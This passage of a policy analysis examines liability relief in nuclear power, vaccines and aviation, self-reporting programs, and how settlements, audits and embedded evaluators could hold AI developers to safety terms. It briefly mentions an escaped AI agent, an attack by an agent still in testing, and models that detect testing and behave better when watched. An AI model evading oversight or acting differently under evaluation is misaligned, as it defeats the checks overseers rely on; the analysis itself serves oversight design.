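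An AI developer could face a similar charge if it deliberately misled a federal agency about an incident, even in a voluntary report, since lying to a federal agency about a matter it handles is generally a crime. Staying silent is usually legal unless the law requires disclosure. A developer that told the White House task force nothing about an escaped agent would therefore be legally safer than one that reported the escape and lied about part of it. A mandatory federal reporting rule, like the one in the June House draft, would give prosecutors a much stronger basis for such cases.

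### How often companies reoffend

Nobody knows whether these agreements reduce corporate crime. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether they worked. Of the 152 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements the office counted, 48 required a monitor. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett found that about a quarter of 255 agreements from 2001 to 2012 required one. Most companies in both samples therefore reported on themselves, as Boeing did.

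In 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't measure what share of companies offend again after an agreement, and a bank with 200,000 employees has many more chances to break the law than a small firm does. A fair test would compare companies that received agreements with similar companies that were convicted, but prosecutors convict few large companies.

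Prosecutors also rarely declare a breach, according to NYU's *Keeping Deferred Corporate Charges Deferred*. But they do sometimes carry out the threat. UBS, a Swiss bank, pleaded guilty in 2015 after breaking an agreement over interest-rate manipulation. Ericsson, a telecom company, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the bribery offenses covered by its 2019 agreement and paid hundreds of millions of dollars more. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, points out that Ericsson had withheld evidence from prosecutors, whereas Boeing was accused of running a poor compliance program. Prosecutors can show fairly easily that a company hid a document, but whether a compliance program is good enough is a matter of opinion, which makes it easier for them to compromise.

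When enforcement is rare, the penalty has to be very large. Suppose a company would save $300 million by neglecting its duties, prosecutors have a 40% chance of noticing, and they act on a quarter of the breaches they notice. The company then has a 10% chance of being penalized, so the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion to make neglect unprofitable. Boeing's second deal cost it about $1.1 billion, of which $455 million was spending on its own programs.

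In *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (2017), a mainly theoretical article, law professors Jennifer Arlen and Marcel Kahan question whether prosecutors should impose compliance duties so often. They argue that a large enough fine should normally give a company reason to police itself. Duties and monitors make sense when managers personally benefit from tolerating misconduct, because shareholders bear the fine. This might apply to an AI developer whose executives' wealth depends on releasing a model before a competitor does. By the same reasoning, a monitor should report to someone other than those executives.

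### The department's new policies

In a policy dated 12 May 2025, the Justice Department's Criminal Division told prosecutors to use monitors more sparingly and control their costs. It also said that agreements should rarely last more than three years, and it ended some monitorships early. Boeing and the department reached the outline of their deal the same day. In March 2026 the department adopted a common policy for nearly all corporate criminal cases, under which companies that promptly report their own crimes, cooperate and fix the problem can usually avoid charges.

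A three-year term is shorter than the ten-year terms in Meta's settlement with the states or the 20 years of a typical FTC order, but it would still cover several generations of AI models. A more serious problem is that the Justice Department decides throughout the term whether to enforce the agreement, and its leaders can change in that time, as they did in Boeing's case.

The 2025 policy still leaves room to argue for monitoring AI developers. Prosecutors must consider whether another part of the government already oversees the company, and in Boeing's case they relied on the FAA's inspectors. No federal agency has inspectors stationed at AI companies, so prosecutors could not cite similar oversight as a reason to leave a frontier developer without a monitor.

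## Whether relief makes companies less careful: nuclear power, vaccines, aircraft and self-reporting

Reactor owners, vaccine makers and small-aircraft manufacturers have been protected from some liability for decades, and there is little evidence that any of them became careless as a result. But a federal agency had to approve their products before anyone could use them, and no agency does this for AI models. Programs that waive penalties for companies that report their own violations have a more mixed record. Most of the violations that companies disclosed to the Environmental Protection Agency were minor, and in 2007 Southwest Airlines kept flying aircraft after reporting that it had missed their inspections for cracks.

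### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, investors hesitated to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the industry would owe the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with encouraging private investment. In return, owners have to contribute to three layers of compensation, whose current amounts come from the Congressional Research Service (2025):

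1. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total.
3. A surcharge of 5% can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.

The industry owes nothing beyond that. According to the NRC, Congress has committed to consider whether victims need more help, but it hasn't promised any particular amount. The Act also helps victims by not requiring them to prove negligence after a sufficiently serious accident.

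Critics call the cap a subsidy, since owners pay nothing to insure the public against damage above it. The value of the subsidy depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the worst accident would cause $200 billion of damage, about $184 billion of it above the cap. The free coverage is then worth about $184,000 per reactor per year if each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident every year, and about $18 million if the chance is one in 10,000.

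Published estimates of the subsidy from the nuclear liability cap have varied widely too. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes recalculated it in 1998 as about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that it came to less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Estimates for AI would probably differ even more, because experts disagree widely about the chance of a disaster. A legislature that capped AI developers' liability would therefore have little idea how large a subsidy it was granting.

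No American accident has drawn on the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, far less than the cap. This doesn't show that the cap is harmless, because the country has no commercial reactors without the same protection to compare against.

The cap limits only what owners owe other people, so their own potential losses also give them strong reasons to be careful. The owner of Three Mile Island lost a nearly new reactor and faced a cleanup that cost about $1 billion. By contrast, an AI developer whose model helps someone attack a power grid will usually still have the model, though it may lose customers.

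Under the pooled payments, a company that causes an accident owes no more per reactor than one that ran its plants perfectly, so the pool does little to penalize the company at fault. But it gives every owner a reason to worry about the others' safety, as Friedman's plan for shared liability would for AI developers. After Three Mile Island, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants, though fear of tougher regulation was probably at least as important a motive as the pool.

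The most important safeguard is the NRC, which can refuse a license or shut down a reactor. But its rules can change much faster than the liability cap. In 2024 Congress extended Price-Anderson to 2065 and called for more efficient licensing. President Trump issued executive orders on the same subject in May 2025. The NRC has since issued new regulations and proposed others, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Faster licensing may be just as safe, but the industry will keep its liability protection even if it isn't. An AI statute could avoid this by making the protection expire if the safety rules lapse or an agency weakens them.

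### Vaccines

The vaccine industry had a stronger case for relief than most, because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. The Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced only nine product liability suits over it between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

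The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most vaccine injury claims to a federal program. Families can win compensation without proving anyone was at fault, and for injuries on an official list they don't have to prove the vaccine was the cause. A vaccine tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented pays for the awards, which have totaled more than $5 billion. Damages for pain and suffering can't exceed $250,000. Families who reject the program's decision can still sue the manufacturer, but only on limited grounds.

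In *Bruesewitz*, parents argued that a 1992 vaccination had caused their daughter Hannah's seizures and that the manufacturer should have sold a safer design. The Court held, six to two, that the Act bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Families can still sue over contaminated batches and inadequate warnings.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent made much the same argument against immunity that Weil makes about AI. The FDA checks that a vaccine is safe and effective, but Sotomayor argued that immunity left nobody to make manufacturers adopt better designs as science advanced. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that the FDA, the compensation program and federal monitoring already gave companies reason to improve.

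The monitoring has caught at least one dangerous product quickly. The Act requires doctors and manufacturers to report certain injuries after vaccination, and a national database has collected these reports since 1990. The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in August 1998. By July 1999 the database held 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants, and federal officials recommended suspending use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October.

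Manufacturers also introduced safer designs after they gained protection. In 1996 the FDA licensed a whooping cough vaccine for infants that used purified parts of the bacterium instead of whole cells and caused fewer side effects. This is weak evidence against the prediction that protected companies would stop improving their products. Japan had used vaccines of this type since 1981, and nobody can tell whether American infants would have received them sooner if manufacturers had still faced the threat of lawsuits.

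Much of this system could work for chatbots. Like a vaccine, a chatbot reaches millions of people, so rare injuries show up in statistics if someone collects the data. A small charge on each subscription could fund payments to families without a long fight over fault. The system is much less suitable for catastrophes, because the first report of an engineered pandemic might come too late, whereas regulators could withdraw RotaShield after 15 reports.

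### Small aircraft

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protected manufacturers without requiring anything in return. It ended their liability for accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old, with exceptions for cases such as knowing misrepresentation, according to AVweb's *GARA*. Small aircraft last for decades, so before the Act a company could be sued over a plane it had built in the 1930s. Cessna had stopped making small planes because of such lawsuits and resumed soon after the Act passed.

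#### What happened to accidents

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used the 18-year cutoff to test whether manufacturers' liability affects how much care pilots and owners take, rather than how much care manufacturers take. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Being able to sue Cessna after a crash gives a pilot slightly less reason to avoid one.

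They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared the change in accident risk after 1994 for planes over 18 years old with the change for younger planes, which manufacturers remained liable for. The comparison accounted for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture, and for yearly changes that affected all aircraft.

In their preferred estimate, the chance that an older plane would have an accident in a given year fell by 11.2%. They checked the result in several ways:

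- They looked only at planes that turned 18 after the Act passed. The accident risk fell by almost the same amount, 11.6%, as each plane crossed the cutoff.
- They pretended that Congress had passed the Act in 1987. The effect disappeared, which suggests that the real Act caused it.
- They compared planes aged 17 with planes aged 19. The estimated fall was about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

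The version published in 2012 put the fall at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

#### Why pilots may have become more careful

Owners seem to have flown their old planes less often and more cautiously. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous and was already uncommon, fell by about two-thirds. Pilots also became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

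The evidence on seat belts and flight plans comes from accident reports, a biased source because careful pilots are less likely to crash. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots about equally. In these accidents, the share of planes inspected in the previous year rose by 14.5%.

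It is less clear which accidents became rarer. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell, and by almost 100%, which the economists thought was too much. They also estimated in that version that the Act would have saved about 58 lives a year at 1993 accident levels, assuming that fatal accidents fell as much as minor ones. In the published version, major accidents that involved no mechanical failure did fall.

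#### Why the study says little about manufacturers

The study can't show whether protected manufacturers take less care. A company that built a plane in 1970 couldn't redesign it in 1994, so the comparison isolates the behavior of pilots. For planes already built, the Act resembled a release of claims over past conduct. But under the Act, manufacturers would also owe nothing for accidents after 2013 in a plane they sold in 1995. Nobody has shown whether they designed these newer planes less carefully, and aviation law still required the FAA to approve each design.

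Liability can also reduce safety by making new products more expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Liability could similarly make AI developers slow to replace an old, easily manipulated model with a safer one, though this seems unlikely at the moment because they release new models every few months.

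The lesson from pilots applies to some AI users. A company that gives an AI agent access to its bank account can supervise the agent, and might do so more carefully if it couldn't sue the developer. But a hospital attacked by someone else's agent can improve only its own security and can't control the agent, so losing the right to sue would mostly leave it worse off.

Developers also keep more control over their products than Cessna had over a plane from 1970. They can update or withdraw any model that runs on their own servers. Only models with published weights resemble old aircraft in this respect, and the Future of Life Institute's model legislation sets a five-year cutoff for them, compared with 18 years for aircraft.

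### Self-reporting by pilots and airlines

Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems to NASA instead of to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it passes the information on. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached this confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

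A pilot who reports a violation within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must be accidental and can't involve a crime or an accident, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still use evidence from other sources to investigate and record a violation. Reporting therefore leaves the pilot no worse off, and the government waives penalties only for accidental violations, which penalties do least to prevent.

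Airlines have a separate program for reporting their own violations directly to the FAA. If an airline fixes the problem, it pays no penalty. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) describes the worst known abuse of the program. In March 2007 Southwest told an FAA inspector that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. The FAA's own rules required Southwest to ground them. The inspector instead encouraged the airline to file a formal disclosure that would protect it from a penalty.

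Southwest kept flying the planes for eight days after it first told the FAA, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When it inspected them, it found cracks in five. The manager who handled its disclosures had worked for the same FAA inspector until two weeks before joining the airline. Two other FAA inspectors raised the alarm, and the agency later proposed a fine of more than $10 million.

The FAA then required senior managers to approve each disclosure, but checks on airlines' repairs remained weak. In 2014 the inspector general's office reviewed 110 disclosures and found no details of a follow-up inspection for 77 of them (DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014)). One new inspector accepted three reports of flights with too few attendants before realizing that the FAA had already accepted nine similar reports from the same airline. A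 later FAA investigation found that the office overseeing Southwest had wrongly let the airline use the program for several ineligible events, including two accidents in 2019.

Reports also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, blamed the FAA partly for failing to review the data it had on helicopter routes. One witness told investigators that managers had often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made a facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

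### What companies tell the EPA

The EPA's audit policy, which dates from 1995, offers a similar trade to companies that break environmental law. An EPA fine has two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other takes back what the company saved by breaking the law. According to the EPA, a company can escape the whole gravity part if it:

- finds the violation through its own systematic checks;
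- reports it within 21 days, before the government would probably have found it;
- fixes it, usually within 60 days, and prevents it from happening again.

The agency can still collect what a company saved by breaking the law, so the company can't profit by violating it and then confessing. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify for relief.

Between 1995 and 2020, more than 10,000 organizations used the policy to disclose violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to the EPA (2021). More than half of these violations concerned a single law, which requires companies to tell the authorities about hazardous chemicals.

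#### Mostly minor violations

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed in the 1990s with about 20,000 that the EPA handled in the usual way. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17.0% of the others. The average fine, before any reduction, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one the EPA handled in its own administrative process. For example, the telephone company GTE disclosed that it had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites.

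The difference is partly a result of the rules, since the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that the structure of the fines discourages companies from reporting expensive violations. Suppose a company would owe a fine of *F*, the policy waives a share *x* of it, and the EPA has a probability *p* of finding the violation without help. Reporting costs the company (1 − *x*) × *F*, while silence costs it *p* × *F* on average. It should therefore report only if

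*x* > 1 − *p*

GTE saved about $52,000 by breaking the law, and the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million. The policy waived about 98% of its fine, so reporting made sense if GTE saw more than a 2% chance of getting caught. A factory that saved $1 million by not replacing a filter, and faced a gravity fine of $1 million on top of that, would have only half its fine waived. Reporting would make sense only if it thought the EPA had more than a 50% chance of finding out.

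An AI developer would make the same calculation. It has good reason to report an agent that filed visa applications on a government website, because the government may well notice. A dangerous ability found in an internal test is much easier to hide, so a waiver of penalties might not be enough to persuade the developer to report it. The developer might also fear that a report would delay a profitable release, and a waiver would not compensate it for the delay.

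#### Whether companies that disclose become safer

A company that discloses only minor violations may still be checking its operations more carefully. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) tested this by matching 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with thousands of others in the same industries with similar inspection and violation histories. For the facilities with suitable data, it counted abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as from a ruptured tank.

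After a facility disclosed a violation, its abnormal releases fell by 20% compared with those at facilities that had not disclosed one. Almost all of the reduction came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. Releases fell by 7% at facilities with recent violations, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Regulators seem to have noticed the difference. They inspected disclosing facilities with clean records 23% less often than similar facilities that had not disclosed, but did not significantly reduce inspections of other disclosing facilities. This saved both regulators and facilities effort without obviously reducing safety. But the facilities reported their own toxic releases, so if fewer inspections made them less careful about reporting, releases would have appeared to fall even if they hadn't.

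So the disclosures don't have to be serious to be useful, but a regulator learns much more from them when the company already has a good record. Regulators would have little basis for deciding which frontier AI developers had earned fewer inspections, because there are only a few developers, their records are short, and several have disclosed incidents late.

### Which safeguards AI developers have

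Liability relief appears to have done the least harm where something other than liability kept companies careful. The table lists the main safeguards in these industries and whether AI has them.

| Safeguard | Where it existed | AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **An agency approves the product before use** | Reactors, vaccines, aircraft designs | No |
| **An accident badly hurts whoever can prevent it** | Reactor owners, pilots | Partly; developers may lose customers |
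| **Victims can get paid without proving fault** | Vaccines, serious reactor accidents | No |
| **Outsiders can detect harm early** | Vaccines | Rarely |
| **Relief excludes deliberate or serious violations** | NASA's reporting system, the EPA's policy | Depends on the proposal |

Prior approval matters most, because it doesn't depend on the company's incentives. Ball's certification scheme would include a form of prior approval, although his private regulators would be less independent than the NRC. Illinois SB 3444 would provide neither prior approval nor a compensation fund. It would also protect companies only from liability for the largest disasters, whereas the EPA and NASA programs exclude serious harm.

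Protection for incident reports, of the kind the White House discussed in November 2026, is easier to justify. As in the NASA system, developers could report to a body that can't punish them, and have penalties waived only for accidental violations that caused no serious harm. Southwest's case suggests that the developer should also have to stop using the faulty system until it has fixed the problem, and that someone other than the official who accepted the report should check the repair.

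## Whether AI safety terms can be written, checked and updated

A settlement may last ten years, but developers release new models every few months and no accepted test shows that a model is safe. Useful terms are still possible if outsiders can see how the developer works and someone has the power to update the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit outside assessors in late 2026, but kept much of the control over what the assessors can see and publish. A court order could reduce that control. A developer would still weigh the profit from breaking the order against the chance of getting caught, so a small fixed fine would not deter it.

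### Terms that require an action or a result

Like the bills on legal protection, a settlement can require a developer to take certain actions or achieve certain results, but the developer can meet either kind of requirement without becoming much safer.

| Term | What an outsider checks | How a developer could comply cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety report** | Whether the report appeared on time | Write little of substance |
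| **Run a test before each release** | The test records | Choose a test the model will pass |
| **Report incidents by a deadline** | The developer's internal records | Look less hard for incidents |
| **Admit an auditor** | Whether the auditor got the access it asked for | Pick a lenient auditor |
| **Keep testers from getting weapons help in 1,000 attempts** | The result | Train the model to refuse only the kinds of request the testers use |

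A required result is usually harder to evade, but people can honestly disagree about whether a developer has achieved it. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, the company put the estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

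If a settlement had required a three-month pause once AI doubled the pace of research, the developer would argue that an estimate of 1.97 is below 2, and the state would reply that nobody can measure the pace that precisely. METR's main estimate for the period after October 2025 was about 1.9, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A better term would specify the measure and who calculates it, and would require the pause when the top of the likely range passes 2. This would sometimes cause an unnecessary pause, but it would give the developer a reason to help make the measurement more precise.

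Tests of a finished model also miss some of the most serious risks. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explains why in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do damage while the company is using it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model. And some models can tell when they are being tested, so they may behave better than usual. Testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development.

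A model can become more dangerous after an audit if the developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A settlement could use the same rule, so that an auditor's approval of an agent without internet access would end when the developer connected it. The settlement would have to list the changes that end an approval, because developers adjust their systems constantly and can't wait for an auditor every time.

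### How much an audit can establish

Ball and Weil disagree about liability, but both contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which appeared in January 2026. It proposes four levels of assurance, each of which gives more confidence than the one before:

1. **Limited.** Auditors spend weeks or a few months testing one system. They can question several versions of the model and switch its safety filters off, but see little of the company's private information.
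2. **Moderate.** Over several months, auditors also read internal safety documents and samples of training logs, interview staff, and repeat some of the company's own tests.
3. **High.** Auditors stay for years, can inspect the inner workings of every model, and can look into anything that worries them.
4. **Very high.** Auditors continuously check the company's models, hardware and management for deliberate deception, thoroughly enough to verify an international treaty.

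The paper recommends limited assurance for all frontier developers and, soon, moderate assurance for the most advanced ones. It describes the two higher levels as not yet feasible.

The lower levels of assurance can reveal honest mistakes but are less likely to expose fraud. This is a problem for settlements of deception claims, such as those from several states that accuse OpenAI of misleading the public. A settlement signed now would need other safeguards against lying, such as sworn statements from executives and protection for employees who talk to the auditor. It could also require moderate assurance at first and high assurance once an independent body finds it practical.

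Auditors also need to be independent of the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require them to disclose financial ties to the developer and to wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to developers paying their own auditors. A settlement makes an alternative fairly easy to arrange, because the developer can pay a fixed sum into a fund at the start and the state can use that fund to hire the auditor.

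### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

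The terms vary a good deal. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | **METR at Anthropic** | **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | **Transluce at OpenAI** |
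|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| **Access** | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of past runs |
| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what fits | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
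| **Other limits on publishing** | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation with any OpenAI employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

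The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying restriction, because the Hugging Face attack came from an agent still in testing. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. The committee can halt a model's release under the company's agreement with California, so it could act on a danger even if the public never hears about it.

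Anthropic still has a lot of control over what an outside assessor can publish, though its terms look more generous. From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

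Some critics doubt that METR can check Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. The concern is reasonable, but METR has been willing to question Anthropic's account of its own threshold, which is some evidence of independence. Gyges's other complaint, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the evaluators to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

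### What a court order would add

A consent decree could require the developer to keep an assessor for a fixed term. If the developer refused to hand over records or let the assessor interview an employee, a judge could order it to cooperate and penalize it if it disobeyed. At present, an assessor that OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can do little more than tell the public.

The decree could also give the government the unredacted report. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. She declined to share the full report or the missing information, which she said was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

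Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence has some merit, because publishing a method that doubles the speed of AI research could worsen the race that worries Amodei. That justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that can protect it. A decree could let a few state officials and their technical advisers read everything, and have a neutral expert decide what the public can see. The expert would withhold research methods and dangerous technical details but would publish failed safety tests.

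Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access. The proposal would not answer Gyges's main objection if each developer remained free to end the arrangement.

### Clauses that make terms enforceable

A snap-back clause, which revives the original claims after a breach, works best if the developer admits the important facts when it signs, as Boeing did, because witnesses forget and companies delete old records. The clause should apply only to serious breaches listed in the agreement, such as releasing a model before a required test. Officials would probably never use a clause that allowed a late report to revive a $5 billion lawsuit. The agreement must also specify whether the state has to return the money it has already received.

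Tolling pauses the deadline for filing a lawsuit. Suppose a state has four years to sue over something a chatbot did in 2026, and the developer breaks its settlement in 2031. Without tolling, the snap-back would restore a claim that had expired. The pause should last for the whole agreement and at least a year afterward, as Boeing's did, so that officials have time to investigate a breach that happens in the final months. Some states limit how far parties can extend a deadline, so the lawyers need to check the state's rules before relying on tolling.

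The state can also require a deposit. The developer might pay $500 million into an account at the start and get $50 million back after each year in which it passes its audits. After a breach, the developer would have to sue to recover the money, instead of the state having to sue to collect it. Any money the developer forfeits should go to an independent testing body, because officials would have a financial reason to find breaches if the money went into the state's budget.

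With preset penalties, the state doesn't have to prove how much harm a breach caused, which may be impossible when a skipped test led to no accident. But American courts often refuse to enforce a contract that sets damages far above the likely loss. It is safer to put the amounts in a consent decree, as environmental regulators often do.

A duty that binds buyers, like the one in Boeing's agreement, should apply even if an AI company sells only its model weights, since a buyer may not want anything else. It can't bind people who download weights the developer has published, so any required tests have to come before publication.

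Scheduled revision matters more for AI than for cigarettes or aircraft. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a party seeking to change a decree over another's objection must show a significant change in facts or law, and normally can't rely on a change it expected when it signed. Everyone expects AI to change, so a judge might refuse to update an old test. The agreement should set a date each year for revising the tests. If the two sides can't agree, each could submit a final proposal for a neutral expert to choose between, which discourages extreme demands. The old test should stay in force until the expert decides, so that the developer can't gain by stalling. Any change that weakens the terms should require public notice and a judge's approval, so that a friendly official can't quietly cancel them, as the FTC did for Rytr.

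Finally, several governments can have the right to enforce the same terms. If California, Texas and Iowa could each go to court, a newly elected attorney general in one state could not end enforcement alone. But the states might interpret the terms differently or wait for each other to act. Sending every dispute to one court would keep the interpretation consistent, and paying one state's office to lead the monitoring would make clear who is responsible for it.

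### When breaking the agreement pays

Suppose a developer has promised to let outsiders test a new model for three months before release. It could secretly cut the test short and release the model early, earning an extra $600 million. These figures are invented.

The developer profits from the breach when

*G* > *q* × (*F* + *S*)

where *G* is the gain from releasing early, *q* is the probability that a government discovers the breach and acts on it, *F* is the penalty, and *S* is what the developer expects to lose if the old claims come back. If those claims are worth $5 billion and the state has a 30% chance of winning, *S* is $1.5 billion.

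| Terms | Chance of a penalty (*q*) | Loss if penalized (*F* + *S*) | Expected loss | Profit from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed $20 million fine** | 100% | $20 million | $20 million | $580 million |
| **$1 billion penalty** | 30% | $1 billion | $300 million | $300 million |
| **$1 billion penalty and snap-back** | 30% | $2.5 billion | $750 million | −$150 million |
| **$1 billion penalty and snap-back** | 20% | $2.5 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
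| **$1 billion penalty and a resident assessor** | 80% | $1 billion | $800 million | −$200 million |

The small fine doesn't deter a breach even when the developer is certain to pay it, because it is much smaller than the developer's gain from the breach. The snap-back changes the developer's choice when the chance of a penalty is 30%, but not when it is 20%. With both the penalty and the snap-back in place, the developer has a reason to comply only if that chance is above 24%.

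A resident assessor helps more here than the snap-back because someone inside the company would probably notice that the test had ended early. But *q* also depends on whether officials act, so an assessor who reports every breach adds nothing to deterrence if the attorney general ignores the reports.

Fixed penalties also deter less as the developer grows. If its revenue tripled, an early release might earn $1.8 billion, and the combined threat of $2.5 billion would deter it only if the chance of a penalty exceeded 72%. The agreement could instead set the penalty at a multiple of what the model earned while it should have been off the market. With a 25% chance of a penalty, any multiple above four would make the breach unprofitable, regardless of the company's size. A judge could calculate the penalty from sales records, though the two sides would still argue about how many customers would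 have bought an older model anyway.

The arithmetic leaves out the company's reputation and employees who might refuse to cut the test short. It also leaves out the people an unsafe model might hurt, who gain nothing from a penalty that comes too late. For the most dangerous breaches, the assessor should be able to alert the state at once, and the state should be able to ask a judge to stop the release.

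### Whether detailed terms freeze poor practice

One objection is that detailed terms encourage companies to satisfy the letter of an agreement and ignore dangers it doesn't mention. For example, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, while safety problems continued despite formal compliance. An AI developer could likewise pass every test required by a 2027 settlement while its staff avoided looking into a new danger.

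Annual revision and an assessor who can investigate beyond the listed tests both help with this. The settlement should also adopt the rule that ARI wants for federal standards, under which compliance creates no immunity, so that negligence law could still require more than the agreement does. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat owner responsible for lacking a working radio, although most tugboats also lacked one. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo.

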